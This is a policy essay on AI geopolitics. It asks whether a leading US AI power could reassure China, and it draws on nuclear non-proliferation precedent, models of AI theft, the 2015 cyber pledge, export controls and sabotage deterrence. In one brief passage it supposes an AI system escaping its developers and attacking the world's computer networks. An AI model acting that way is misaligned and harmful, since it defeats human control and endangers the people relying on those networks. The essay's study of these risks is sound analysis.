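Governments have traded technology for restraint before. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed an international agency to spread the peaceful uses of nuclear energy, and the IAEA began work in 1957. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 made the trade more explicit.

The United States and the Soviet Union first wanted a treaty that only stopped nuclear weapons from spreading. Many other governments objected to a rule that would let five countries keep their bombs and forbid everyone else to build any. Some of the objectors could have built a bomb within a decade, according to a 1958 American intelligence estimate, so the superpowers needed their signatures. Developing countries fought hard for Article IV, which protects their right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of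 equipment and information for that purpose (Sasikumar, 2009). In return, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections.

Stafford and Trager see their Goldilocks effect in these negotiations. They argue that the superpowers made concessions because several countries were close enough to a bomb to worry them, and most of those countries were far enough from one to prefer help with nuclear power. The scholar Dane Swango disagrees, arguing that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced the bomb, and was willing to share nuclear technology with some states outside the treaty. But he also reports that non-aligned states and the superpowers' allies refused to join without something in exchange.

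About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty may well have helped, along with American and Soviet protection of their allies. It is a weaker precedent for a deal between the United States and China, because the main rivals of the time, the United States and the Soviet Union, wrote the treaty together and kept their own bombs. China had tested a bomb in 1964 and counted as one of the five nuclear powers, so the treaty did not require it to give up its weapons programme in exchange for reactors.

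### Did peaceful help spread the bomb?

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that civilian nuclear help made countries more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a security threat. He collected more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes.

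Even help that looked harmless, such as training scientists or supplying a research reactor, raised the risk of proliferation. Fuhrmann concludes that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist. In one of his cases, India, the plutonium in the 1974 nuclear test came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

Governments that already wanted a bomb had good reason to seek civilian help as cover, which may explain part of the pattern. Matthew Kroenig, one of four scholars who replied to Fuhrmann in the same journal (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010, *Correspondence*), had linked the spread of the bomb in his own research to a narrower category of sensitive help, such as plants that produce bomb material. Fuhrmann's study also found that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start weapons programmes. Sharing may therefore be safer when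 the recipient has made a formal promise and accepted inspections, though countries that never wanted a bomb would also have been the most willing to sign.

Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) offers the main evidence against the idea that nuclear power leads to weapons. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited power reactors and never pursued a bomb. Of the 17 countries that pursued one after 1954, only five had begun a nuclear energy programme first, and only Argentina already had a working power reactor.

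Miller accepts that nuclear energy makes a bomb technically easier to build, but thinks it also creates political obstacles. Foreign suppliers and inspectors can see more of what a country with an energy programme is doing. Such a country also has more to lose from sanctions, because 31 countries have nuclear power but only 12 make fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. A government that wants a bomb may do better to avoid nuclear power and work in secret, as Iraq did after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor.

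Miller and Fuhrmann can both be largely right, because they measured different things. A supplier keeps leverage over the owner of a power station that needs foreign fuel every year, but it gains no lasting leverage by training a physicist, because nobody can take the knowledge back.

An AI leader can restrain a rival by offering help that it can later withdraw, as imported fuel restrains the owner of a reactor. To restrain itself as well, the leader would have to offer help that it cannot withdraw, because the rival could use that help to resume racing. A deal between Washington and Beijing would need both kinds, perhaps older research results that China could keep and computing power that it would lose if it broke the agreement. China would probably value the research results much more, having watched the United States cut off its own allies' access to Anthropic's models in June.

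### Separating safe AI from dangerous AI

Nuclear technology has a fairly clear boundary between civilian and military uses. Most power stations use uranium enriched to about 5%, while bombs usually need about 90%, and an inspector can measure the difference. AI has no comparable measurable threshold. A model that finds flaws in China's own power grid software could probably find them in Taiwan's.

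Suppliers of nuclear equipment can also count it and track it, but *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody can contain model weights after release. If Fuhrmann is right that even training nuclear scientists helped spread the bomb, giving a rival a general-purpose AI model would be much riskier, because the model could itself help with weapons research.

Narrow models avoid some of this danger. A model that spots disease outbreaks in hospital records would be hard to turn into a weapon, and both countries would gain from stopping an epidemic early. But the leader can ask for less in return for a narrower, safer model, and China is very unlikely to give up its most advanced AI research for better outbreak detection.

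Safety techniques may be the easiest thing to share with a rival. Rendall and colleagues mention that the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about electronic locks on nuclear weapons. They think sharing ways to control AI would similarly signal cooperative intentions, and that other states would probably adopt methods that worked. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) gives another Cold War precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured each other's underground nuclear tests. This helped the two governments make progress on arms control.

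Even with an overwhelming lead, a leader would have reason to keep sharing safety techniques, because an accident in a Chinese laboratory could harm Americans too. But China would have little reason to stop racing in return. If its developers could control their systems better, they might feel safer building more powerful ones.

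## Would a reassured rival steal less?

A rival that had agreed to stop racing could still copy the leader's AI in secret. Reassurance would make this less likely only if the rival steals out of fear, but governments and companies also steal technology for other reasons.

### Why a rival might steal

A government that fears domination might steal to narrow the gap before the leader can exploit it. Reassurance addresses this motive most directly, but perhaps not completely. The promise that Patell and Guest discuss covers only Beijing's survival, so even if Beijing believed it, China might still steal to improve its bargaining position over Taiwan or trade.

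The profit motive for theft depends much less on Washington's intentions. A company that copies a competitor's AI model for programming can sell a similar one without paying for most of the research, and it would want to do so no matter how peaceful the competitor's government was.

A state may also steal because it wants to catch up and copying is quicker than inventing. In 1944 several American B-29 bombers landed in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The United States and the Soviet Union were allies at the time, but Stalin kept the bombers and had the designer Andrei Tupolev copy them. The Soviet version flew in 1947.

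A rival can also spy to check what the leader can do. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of its capabilities are often very inaccurate. A rival that stole the weights of an unreleased model could test it directly. Reassurance might increase this kind of spying, because a government that relies on a promise has more reason to check that it is being kept.

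Such checking is sometimes good for both sides. From 1956, photographs from American U-2 spy planes showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range bombers than Washington had feared. A leader could also reduce the need for spying by being more open. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests giving other states regular updates on American AI development and letting them add their own tests for frontier models. A suspicious government would probably accept the updates but keep spying.

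### A threshold for theft

An illustrative calculation shows why reassurance might prevent a war without preventing theft. Suppose domination would cost the rival V_B, and the rival thinks the chance of it is p. Theft would remove a share d of the expected loss and would cost k, which includes the hackers' wages and any punishment the rival expects. Theft therefore saves the rival d × p × V_B, and fear alone justifies it when:

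p > k / (d × V_B)

With V_B = 100, d = 0.5 and k = 2, theft is worthwhile only if p is above 4%. A preventive war that would lose Beijing 20 units is worthwhile only if p is above 20%. If American promises lowered Beijing's estimate of p from 30% to 10%, war would no longer be worthwhile, but theft would still save Beijing 5 units and use up only 2.

The 20% threshold applies to a rival that can only attack or wait. If the rival can also steal, it has a less drastic way to protect itself and will put up with more danger before it attacks.

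| Chance of domination | Loss from waiting | Loss from stealing | Loss from war | Rival's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2 | 3 | 20 | Wait |
| 10% | 10 | 7 | 20 | Steal |
| 30% | 30 | 17 | 20 | Steal |
| 40% | 40 | 22 | 20 | Attack |

With these numbers, the rival attacks only above 36%. Theft could therefore make war less likely if the stolen AI gave the rival some protection in time.

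The value of d is the hardest to estimate. A rival without enough chips could run only a few copies, and a newer American model might make the stolen model obsolete within months. The theft might also fail. If one attempt in ten succeeded and a success removed half the loss, d would be 0.05 and the threshold for theft would rise to 40%. Such a rival would have no reason to steal out of fear, because it would prefer war at anything above 20%.

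Commercial gain changes the result more than any of this. If the stolen AI also brings in a profit of g, theft is worthwhile when p is above (k − g)/(d × V_B). A profit of 1 unit halves the threshold to 2%. With a profit of 3, theft leaves the rival 1 unit better off even when p is zero, so perfect reassurance would not stop it.

Reassurance could still change what the rival steals. If the rival felt safer, it might lose interest in a secret model that finds missile submarines, which offers protection but has no customers. It might still copy a model that writes advertisements, since that model's value is mostly commercial.

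### The 2015 pledge

On September 25, 2015, Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage, or knowingly help anyone else do so. The agreement is a rare case in which a rival promised to steal less and outsiders measured what happened next, although it included no American promise to leave China alone.

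The American security company FireEye looked at 72 hacking groups that it believed were based in China or supported Chinese interests. Its report *Redline Drawn* (2016) counts 262 successful break-ins by these groups from early 2013, 182 of them into American networks. According to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016), the number of intrusions FireEye documented fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016.

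It is hard to credit the pledge for the decline, which started in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) puts the steepest drop in the summer before the agreement, and FireEye suggests that China may have wanted to avoid bad publicity during Xi's visit.

FireEye offered other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officials who used state resources for their own purposes, which probably included some freelance hacking. One of the company's managers told FCW that the reorganisation might have caused an "administrative lull". The United States had also indicted five Chinese officers in May 2014 for hacking American companies and threatened sanctions in September 2015. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, credited the indictments, the sanctions threat and the embarrassment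 of an earlier report that exposed the officers' unit.

None of these explanations depends on China feeling safer. Edward Snowden's leaks in 2013 had revealed the extent of American spying, and China and the United States were quarrelling over islands in the South China Sea. If theft really fell by 90% in those years, a rival can steal much less without trusting the leader more.

Chinese hacking may have fallen less than FireEye reported. FireEye mostly saw what happened on its own customers' networks, so a group that got better at hiding would have looked like one that had stopped. At least one group replaced its tools after a public report exposed them, and some of the new ones were designed to avoid detection. Other hackers found new targets, and Reuters reported more Chinese spying on Russia, Japan, South Korea and the Middle East.

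Theft from American companies also returned. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was breaking the agreement. The next month the Justice Department charged two Chinese men with hacking technology companies and the firms that manage other companies' networks. Prosecutors said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. They also said the campaign against the network firms had begun around 2014, which would mean it continued through the lull.

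The theft resumed, as one would expect if reorganisation had caused the lull. But relations had also become much worse by 2018, when the two countries began a tariff war, so the record does not rule out fear as a cause.

The 2015 agreement covered theft for commercial advantage but not ordinary spying. FireEye found that the two were hard to separate even then, since stolen navigation software could help an airline or a missile. A leading AI model is useful for almost everything, so under a similar pledge Beijing could describe stealing one as national security work. A new pledge would have to forbid the theft of model weights for any purpose.

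### Spying by states with little to fear

If fear were the main reason to steal, America's allies would rarely do it. They do not expect the United States to conquer them, so their p is close to zero.

France is a useful test because by the 1980s it had both an American guarantee and its own nuclear weapons. Pierre Marion, who ran the French foreign intelligence service in 1981 and 1982, later said he had set up a unit to spy on American companies. He considered the two countries political allies but business competitors. Japan was also under American protection, with tens of thousands of American troops defending it, when Hitachi pleaded guilty in 1983 to conspiring to obtain stolen IBM secrets.

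Other allied spying came from fear of a third country. Jonathan Pollard, an American naval intelligence analyst, sold secret documents to Israel in 1984 and 1985. Israel mainly wanted information that Washington had not shared about Arab armies and their Soviet weapons. Taiwan or Japan could similarly steal American AI because they fear China, and an American promise of restraint towards them would not address that fear. Better access to the AI, or more confidence that the United States would defend them, might satisfy them.

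The strongest member of an alliance spies on its allies too. In 2013 German media reported that the NSA had targeted Chancellor Angela Merkel's mobile phone. Germany then sought a mutual no-spying agreement, but Washington would not sign one. The United States had no reason to fear a German attack, so it was presumably trying to learn what Merkel thought and planned.

These cases show that states sometimes steal from countries they don't fear, but they are weak evidence of how often. Nobody has a reliable count of espionage between allies, partly because governments prefer to settle such matters quietly. Allies may well steal much less than China does, partly because they feel safe. But China also has a larger economy than any American ally and many more companies that could use stolen technology, so simply comparing known cases would not settle whether feeling safe reduces theft.

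### Security guarantees and the bomb

Researchers have better data on whether safer states try less hard to get nuclear weapons. In *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation*, Bleek and Lorber (2013) combined a statistical analysis of many countries with a case study of South Korea. They found that a security guarantee from a nuclear-armed ally made a country significantly less inclined to seek its own bomb.

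Earlier studies had disagreed about this, but Bleek and Lorber used better data and worked out why, according to Gartzke and Kroenig (2014) in *Nuclear Posture, Nonproliferation Policy, and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. The relationship held at all three stages Bleek and Lorber examined: exploring a weapons programme, pursuing one and acquiring a bomb.

South Korea fits the finding well. In 1970 the United States announced that it would withdraw about 20,000 troops from the country, and the South Korean government started a secret nuclear weapons programme soon afterwards. Heavy pressure from the United States, rather than reassurance, ended the programme. South Korea depended on the United States for much more than troops. It ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and then gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium.

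Some allies have remained interested in nuclear weapons despite security guarantees. About 30 states have at least considered building them since 1945, and more than half were aligned with the United States. France fits Bleek and Lorber's finding least well, because it joined NATO in 1949 and tested a bomb in 1960.

According to a Hoover Institution essay, Britain and France had "24-carat" security guarantees and built the bomb as a mark of great-power status. This is doubtful for Britain, whose ministers decided to build the bomb two years before NATO existed. It is more plausible for France, but French leaders doubted the guarantee. In 1961 President Charles de Gaulle asked President John F. Kennedy whether the United States would really trade New York for Paris.

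*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) would lead us to expect a state with such doubts to want a bomb. It argues that only very powerful states and weak states without an ironclad guarantee of protection have decided they need one for their security. China is now very powerful, so on this view it would be among the states least likely to give up a decisive technology because of another state's promise.

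More recent evidence suggests that a guarantee has a modest effect on opinion. Between November 2023 and March 2024, 110 officials and policy experts from 16 European NATO countries rated their support for their country getting nuclear weapons on a five-point scale. The average was 1.9. It rose to 2.35 when they imagined that the United States had abandoned their country, but most were still opposed.

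The comparison with AI theft is loose for two reasons. A nuclear guarantee protects an ally from a third country, whereas China would need reassurance about the United States itself. Building a bomb is also much more expensive than stealing AI. Suppose a weapons programme costs 15 units in money and sanctions, and the bomb would remove half the expected loss. The threshold is then 30%, so a guarantee that cut the country's fear from 40% to 10% would stop the programme. It would not stop a theft with a threshold of 4%, because 10% is still above that threshold. So even if Bleek and Lorber are entirely right about nuclear weapons, reassurance could work badly against AI theft.

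### How people have copied American AI

The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve companies and employees who copied AI for profit, at least in part.

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied more than a thousand confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded. He had also applied to a Chinese government talent programme, and wrote that he would help China bring its computing infrastructure up to the international level. Ding seems to have wanted to get rich, but he also knew that his government would reward what he was doing.

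Distillation has happened on a much larger scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax. According to Anthropic, the laboratories mostly wanted Claude's abilities in reasoning, programming and using software tools. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

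Anthropic has an interest in making these campaigns look threatening, but its account describes companies trying to improve their products. MiniMax switched quickly to the newest model, as one would expect of a business keeping up with its competitors. DeepSeek also had Claude write inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions, which would be useful to a company that has to satisfy Chinese censors.

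Google described a similar pattern the same month. Its threat researchers had seen private companies and academics around the world trying to copy its models, including one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts. They had not seen government-backed hacking groups attack its leading models directly. American companies also accuse one another of theft, and fear of foreign domination can't explain those disputes. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, alleging that he took its secrets before leaving for a job at OpenAI.

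These cases suggest that commercial gain is enough to motivate a lot of copying, but they do not show that fear is unimportant. An AI company can see millions of odd questions from fake accounts, and an employer can search a departing engineer's files, but a skilled intelligence service that copied weights might leave no trace. Even if it did, the victim might keep quiet. The public record therefore probably overstates the share of theft that is commercial.

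The commercial and political motives also overlap. Chinese laboratories cannot buy as many advanced chips as they want, so they have more reason to copy results that they lack the computing power to reproduce. The leading American companies also do not officially sell them access to their models. Legal access would remove the need for some of the fake accounts, but laboratories would probably still need them for distillation, since the companies' terms forbid customers to train competing models on the answers.

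### What would count as evidence

To show that reassurance reduces theft, a researcher would have to separate its effect from those of security and penalties, which governments often change at the same time. In 2015 the United States threatened sanctions the same month it signed the pledge, so even if theft had fallen sharply immediately afterwards, it would have been hard to tell which of the two was responsible.

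Researchers could test whether reassurance reduces theft by comparing targets. If the United States gave China a credible assurance, attacks on secret models with military uses should fall more than the copying of commercial chatbots. Suppose attacks on secret models fell from 100 attempts a year to 60, and attempts to copy chatbots fell from 100 to 90. Something that affected all theft, such as a new penalty, might explain a fall of 10 in both. Reassurance could explain the other 30 for the secret models, as long as they had not also become better protected.

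Counting attempts would be difficult, because a drop in detected attempts may only mean that the hackers have become better at hiding. Companies could plant decoy files that look like model weights and watch who tries to take them. Orders from inside an intelligence service would be better evidence. If a defector brought out lists of what Chinese spies had to collect before and after the assurance, and military models ranked lower afterward, fear would be a much more convincing explanation for the thefts. Historians might have to wait decades for such documents.

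### Reassurance compared with security and penalties

Without that evidence, the calculation can still show how the measures might work together. Suppose the rival thinks the chance of domination is 10% and expects a commercial profit of 3, with the other values as before. Theft reduces its expected loss by 5 units, earns it 3 and costs it 2, for a net gain of 6. In the table, better security halves both benefits of theft and raises its cost to 3. Penalties add an expected loss of 3, such as a 30% chance of losing 10.

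| Measure | Rival's gain from theft | Does it steal? |
|---|---|---|
| None | +6 | Yes |
| Reassurance that lowers the chance of domination to 2% | +2 | Yes |
| Penalties | +3 | Yes |
| Better security | +1 | Yes |
| Reassurance and penalties | −1 | No |
| Reassurance and better security | −1 | No |
| Better security and penalties | −2 | No |

The numbers are invented, and other numbers would give a different ranking. A penalty large enough to add an expected loss of 9 would stop the theft by itself. Reassurance could not do that here, because the commercial profit is larger than the cost of stealing. Reassurance becomes useful once security or penalties have made theft unprofitable for a rival that is not afraid.

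Security has improved, but it still cannot reliably stop a determined state. In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to steal model weights. They thought that protection against the best-equipped states was not yet possible and would probably need help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights. At one megabyte per second, a thief would need almost 12 days to copy a one-terabyte model, which gives the company time to notice. But the limit does nothing about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on answers from the company's ordinary service, or about an engineer who remembers how the model works.

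Penalties have a mixed record. They may have contributed to the decline in hacking after 2014, but the five officers the United States indicted that year never stood trial, and the hacking came back. A prison sentence can deter an engineer in California much more easily than an officer in Shanghai. Sanctions on a Chinese laboratory would hurt it, but Beijing might see them as an attempt to hold China back, which would increase the fear that reassurance is supposed to reduce.

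Better security can also be dangerous if the rival is badly frightened. If commercial profit is left out, a rival that puts the chance of domination at 25% would lose 25 units by waiting, 20 by going to war and only 14.5 by stealing, so it would steal. If better security raised the loss from making an attempt from 2 units to 12, the rival would lose 24.5 by stealing, and war would become its best option. A real government would hesitate much longer before starting a war, and might try sabotage or spend more on its own AI first. Still, a leader that closed off theft would have more need to reassure its rival, even if reassurance did very little to reduce theft.

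## Can a state pursue a decisive lead and reassure its rival at the same time?

Better security is one of several policies that protect a lead but may also alarm the rival. Chip controls limit what Chinese companies can build, secrecy hides how far American companies have got, and a president who promises dominance tells Beijing fairly directly to expect to stay behind. The United States could also promise restraint, but Chinese officials would judge that promise by these policies.

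### What Washington did and how Beijing read it

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*. Its opening, as quoted by Asia Times, describes a "race to achieve global dominance" that the United States and its allies must win. In a statement at the front of the plan, President Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative.

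The plan directed the Commerce Department to find ways to check where advanced chips end up, according to *Export Controls and America's AI Action Plan* (2025). It also called for a global AI alliance. Partners whose export controls differed from the American ones could face tariffs and American restrictions on goods they make with American technology, according to the law firm Davis Polk. In Ikenberry's bargain, the leader accepts limits so that its partners will accept its rules, but in this alliance the limits fell mostly on the partners, and the plan contained no offer to China.

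The chip rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 went further. Chinese companies that could not buy the best American chips had been renting them in other countries' data centres. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls, issued the rule to close this gap. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its terms. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China. The threshold equals about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, or less than 1% of the computing power that xAI's Memphis data centre had when it opened. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

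The same rule formally removed a control on model weights that the Biden administration had written and the Trump administration had declined to enforce. This loosened restrictions only slightly, and June's order against Anthropic had already shown that Washington could restrict models without that control.

China's foreign ministry called the chip rule "typical economic coercion" and accused the United States of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule departed from a consensus between the two presidents (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Xi and Trump were due to meet within days (Stanciuc, *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs*, 2026). A month earlier, the ministry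 had objected when Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies*).

These complaints are mainly about trade and the treatment of Chinese companies, and none mentions a fear of conquest. Governments have reasons to hide such fears, so the statements are weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but outside accounts of Chinese experts' views are consistent with them. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, wrote in February 2026 that by most reports these experts did not think China was approaching a moment of profound strategic disadvantage. They expected a gradual competition in which using AI widely would matter as much as having the best model. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, finds that influential people in China are more sceptical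 than those in the United States that current methods will lead to superintelligence.

China may therefore be less afraid than American writers assume, though Mazarr wrote before Mythos Preview and other events that could have changed minds in Beijing. Katzke and Futerman report that Chinese strategists emphasise "asymmetric strategic stability", which depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. If that is what Beijing wants, it might tolerate being the weaker power as long as it could still retaliate. Writers on the subject disagree most about whether an American lead in AI would threaten that ability.

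### If the advantage arrived suddenly

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state that tries for a monopoly on superintelligence will provoke sabotage, from secret interference with training runs to physical attacks on data centres. They compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs, and do not expect rivals to wait and see how it behaves. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and want governments to rely on it to deter anyone from trying for a monopoly.

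In their argument, a rival also has to worry that the leader will lose control of its own AI, and promises of restraint cannot address that fear. If an American system escaped its developers and attacked the world's computer networks, China would suffer even if Washington had kept all its promises. The United States would therefore have to reassure Beijing about its competence as well as its intentions.

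Mazarr and two colleagues at RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would work. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons, and neither would have intelligence reliable enough to know when to strike. Each might watch the other with growing paranoia and attack by mistake. Delaney partly answers these doubts. NATO has never said exactly what a Russian drone must do before an ally shoots it down, yet Russia still holds back. China could also show it was serious by starting with small cyberattacks, which would leave time to negotiate.

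Delaney breaks the prediction into three steps and gives each a probability:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence: 70%.
- If so, China takes action that delays American AI by at least six months: 60%.
- If so, the United States backs down instead of risking a world war: 60%.

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage, or the threat of it, restrains the United States. They also imply a 17% chance that China sabotages American AI and the United States refuses to back down, which is the more frightening result. If reassurance halved the second probability, that risk would fall to about 8%. The estimates are one person's judgement, but they show why even an imperfect promise could be worth making.

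Policies that suit a leader make sabotage deterrence less stable, and vice versa. Delaney suggests that people who favour MAIM should want data centres in remote places, without the very best security, so that a rival can watch and disable them with little loss of life. People who favour an American lead should want hardened data centres, a credible promise not to crush China, and a threat of severe retaliation for sabotage. The promise and the threat are compatible, since both imply that China will be safe if it leaves American AI alone. But the harder the data centres were to attack, the more China would have to trust the promise.

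Katzke and Futerman adopt the assumptions behind the race in order to criticise it. They argue that AI would give a decisive military advantage only if it caused a very rapid leap in capability and defeated nuclear deterrence. If progress were gradual, other states could keep up or intervene early. But if both conditions held, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only a few ways:

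- China might not understand what was at stake, in which case the United States would have no Chinese effort to race against.
- China might not know how close the United States was, which is unlikely when a project needs enormous data centres.
- China might think it was winning, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety.

They do not think the leader could reassure its rival with promises, because no realistic commitment could outweigh a threat to a state's survival. They propose that both countries agree not to build superintelligence and check each other's compliance.

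Whether such an agreement could hold depends on how much a state would gain by racing alone. Katzke and Futerman illustrate their view with a game in which each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country does better by holding back if it sees more than an 11% chance that the other will do the same. If winning alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be 50%, and at 10 or more, holding back would never be the better choice.

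Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from less hopeful payoffs. In his single-round game, the two countries would grow fastest by cooperating but end up sabotaging each other. The prospect of "wonder weapons" makes this worse, while shared dangers, such as AI that nobody can control, could make cooperation possible. So his disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is mostly about how dangerous winning would be. Officials will see a large prize in winning if they think superintelligence would probably obey its owner, but not if they expect a catastrophe.

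Rendall and colleagues would also avoid the race, though they do not claim to know how fast AI will develop. They think a sudden advantage is possible and that nobody can know in advance whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare such speculation to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They also cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people connected with the United States had constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues argue that if the United States openly sought dominance, it could create the Chinese competitor that supporters of that policy already believe in.

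### If nuclear deterrence held

James Fearon, who wrote the standard account of the commitment problem, doubts that AI would cause such a dangerous shift in power. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that even very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could never rehearse the whole operation, and the defender could use decoys, move its missiles at random and keep its command systems off the internet. Even a much richer country with a far better conventional army still could not safely invade a nuclear power.

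If Fearon is right, China has much less to fear from American preponderance, and the United States has much less to fear from China. Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen reach the second conclusion in a January 2026 paper for CSIS, arguing that China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's existence because American nuclear deterrence would still work. They think the United States should try to lead in AI but expect several centres of power, and that a gap in AI matters only if it is large enough to endanger the American homeland.

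Lonergan and Jensen would rely less on punishing trade measures, partly because China can retaliate. It supplies 98% of the world's gallium and processes 90% of its rare earth minerals. The risk of retaliation weakens the case for chip controls, but a government that expected AI to become decisive within two years might still accept a gallium shortage to stay ahead.

Mazarr assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps and unevenly across fields, and he doubts it will produce weapons able to disarm a nuclear state. He therefore expects a series of limited dangers, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, more than he expects a single sudden shift in power. Under his proposal, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. The United States would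 also show restraint in using new AI capabilities, improve its intelligence on other countries' AI, and above all prepare its society to withstand attacks and accidents.

A mutual promise not to attack AI projects favours whoever is ahead, because a state that is behind and expects to lose everything would be giving up its last chance to prevent that. The promise makes sense for China only if Mazarr is right that no single breakthrough will be decisive. He also suggests hiding and dispersing American AI facilities. This would protect them from sabotage, but it could undermine the promise by making it much harder for China to see whether a breakthrough was close.

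Gradual progress may not be as calming as Mazarr hopes, either. Sarah Kreps argues in the 2025 volume that the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows what rivals' AI can do, and that faster, more open development could be safer. Miles Brundage replies that speed leads companies and governments to neglect safety. Karl Mueller also worries that a mistaken belief in a disarming first strike could start a war.

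Mueller's later paper with David Frelinger, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026), proposes a strategy intended to avoid betting on any one forecast. The United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, without trying to win the race or slow it down. This could work well if an advantage arrived slowly or proved temporary. It would offer much less protection against a sudden advantage that defeated nuclear deterrence, because the country might not survive an attack.

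If China also adopted these defensive strategies, they could reassure it more than an American promise would. A country with secure networks and missile submarines that nobody could find would not need to know what the next American president intended. The United States might benefit from letting China become harder to attack, though few American politicians would defend that idea in an election.

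### The case against parity

People who favour a democratic lead can reasonably reply that two equally strong AI powers might be less stable than one. If AI can speed up its own development, a small difference between them could become a large one within months. If each state had a 5% chance of a decisive breakthrough every year, the chance that at least one would have a breakthrough within ten years would be 64%. Both governments would know this and have reason to cut corners on safety or strike first.

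A lead could also give a careful country time to make its AI systems safe. Aschenbrenner argued that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead by slowing down at the most dangerous stage to do this. Two equal competitors would not have that time unless they could trust each other to slow down together.

Parity would also leave an authoritarian government as strong as any democracy. That government could use AI to watch its citizens so closely that no opposition could form, and it might blockade Taiwan if the United States no longer had the advantage to stop it. Taiwan's 23 million people would bear much of the risk of an arrangement that made the American and Chinese governments feel safer. Katzke and Futerman agree that a world dominated by the United States would be better than one dominated by China or Russia, if the United States remained a liberal democracy. They doubt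 it would remain one after winning such a race.

I find this moral argument more persuasive than the reply's argument about stability. A lead leaves the risk of a breakthrough in place and makes the leader more likely to be the one that achieves it, which is what the rival fears. Rendall and colleagues also point out that Aschenbrenner took for granted that the United States would develop superintelligence before China attacked, and then either intimidate Beijing into accepting its safety rules or disarm and overthrow the Chinese government without unacceptable harm. They see little sign that the Trump administration would use any of its lead to improve safety.

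### When a self-limiting leader would be the better choice

The alternative to American preponderance could be a close race between two states or an agreement that limits both. Which is better depends first on how AI can change the nuclear balance and how quickly.

| Assumption | How much China would need reassurance | What a self-limiting leader could achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear deterrence holds | Little about its survival, more about trade and Taiwan | Useful for keeping allies, but largely unnecessary for preventing a preventive war |
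| Deterrence would fail, but only after years of visible progress | More each year | The best chance, because the limits could be in place while China and others could still punish a violation |
| Deterrence could fail within months | A great deal, immediately | Probably unworkable, unless physical limits were already in place |

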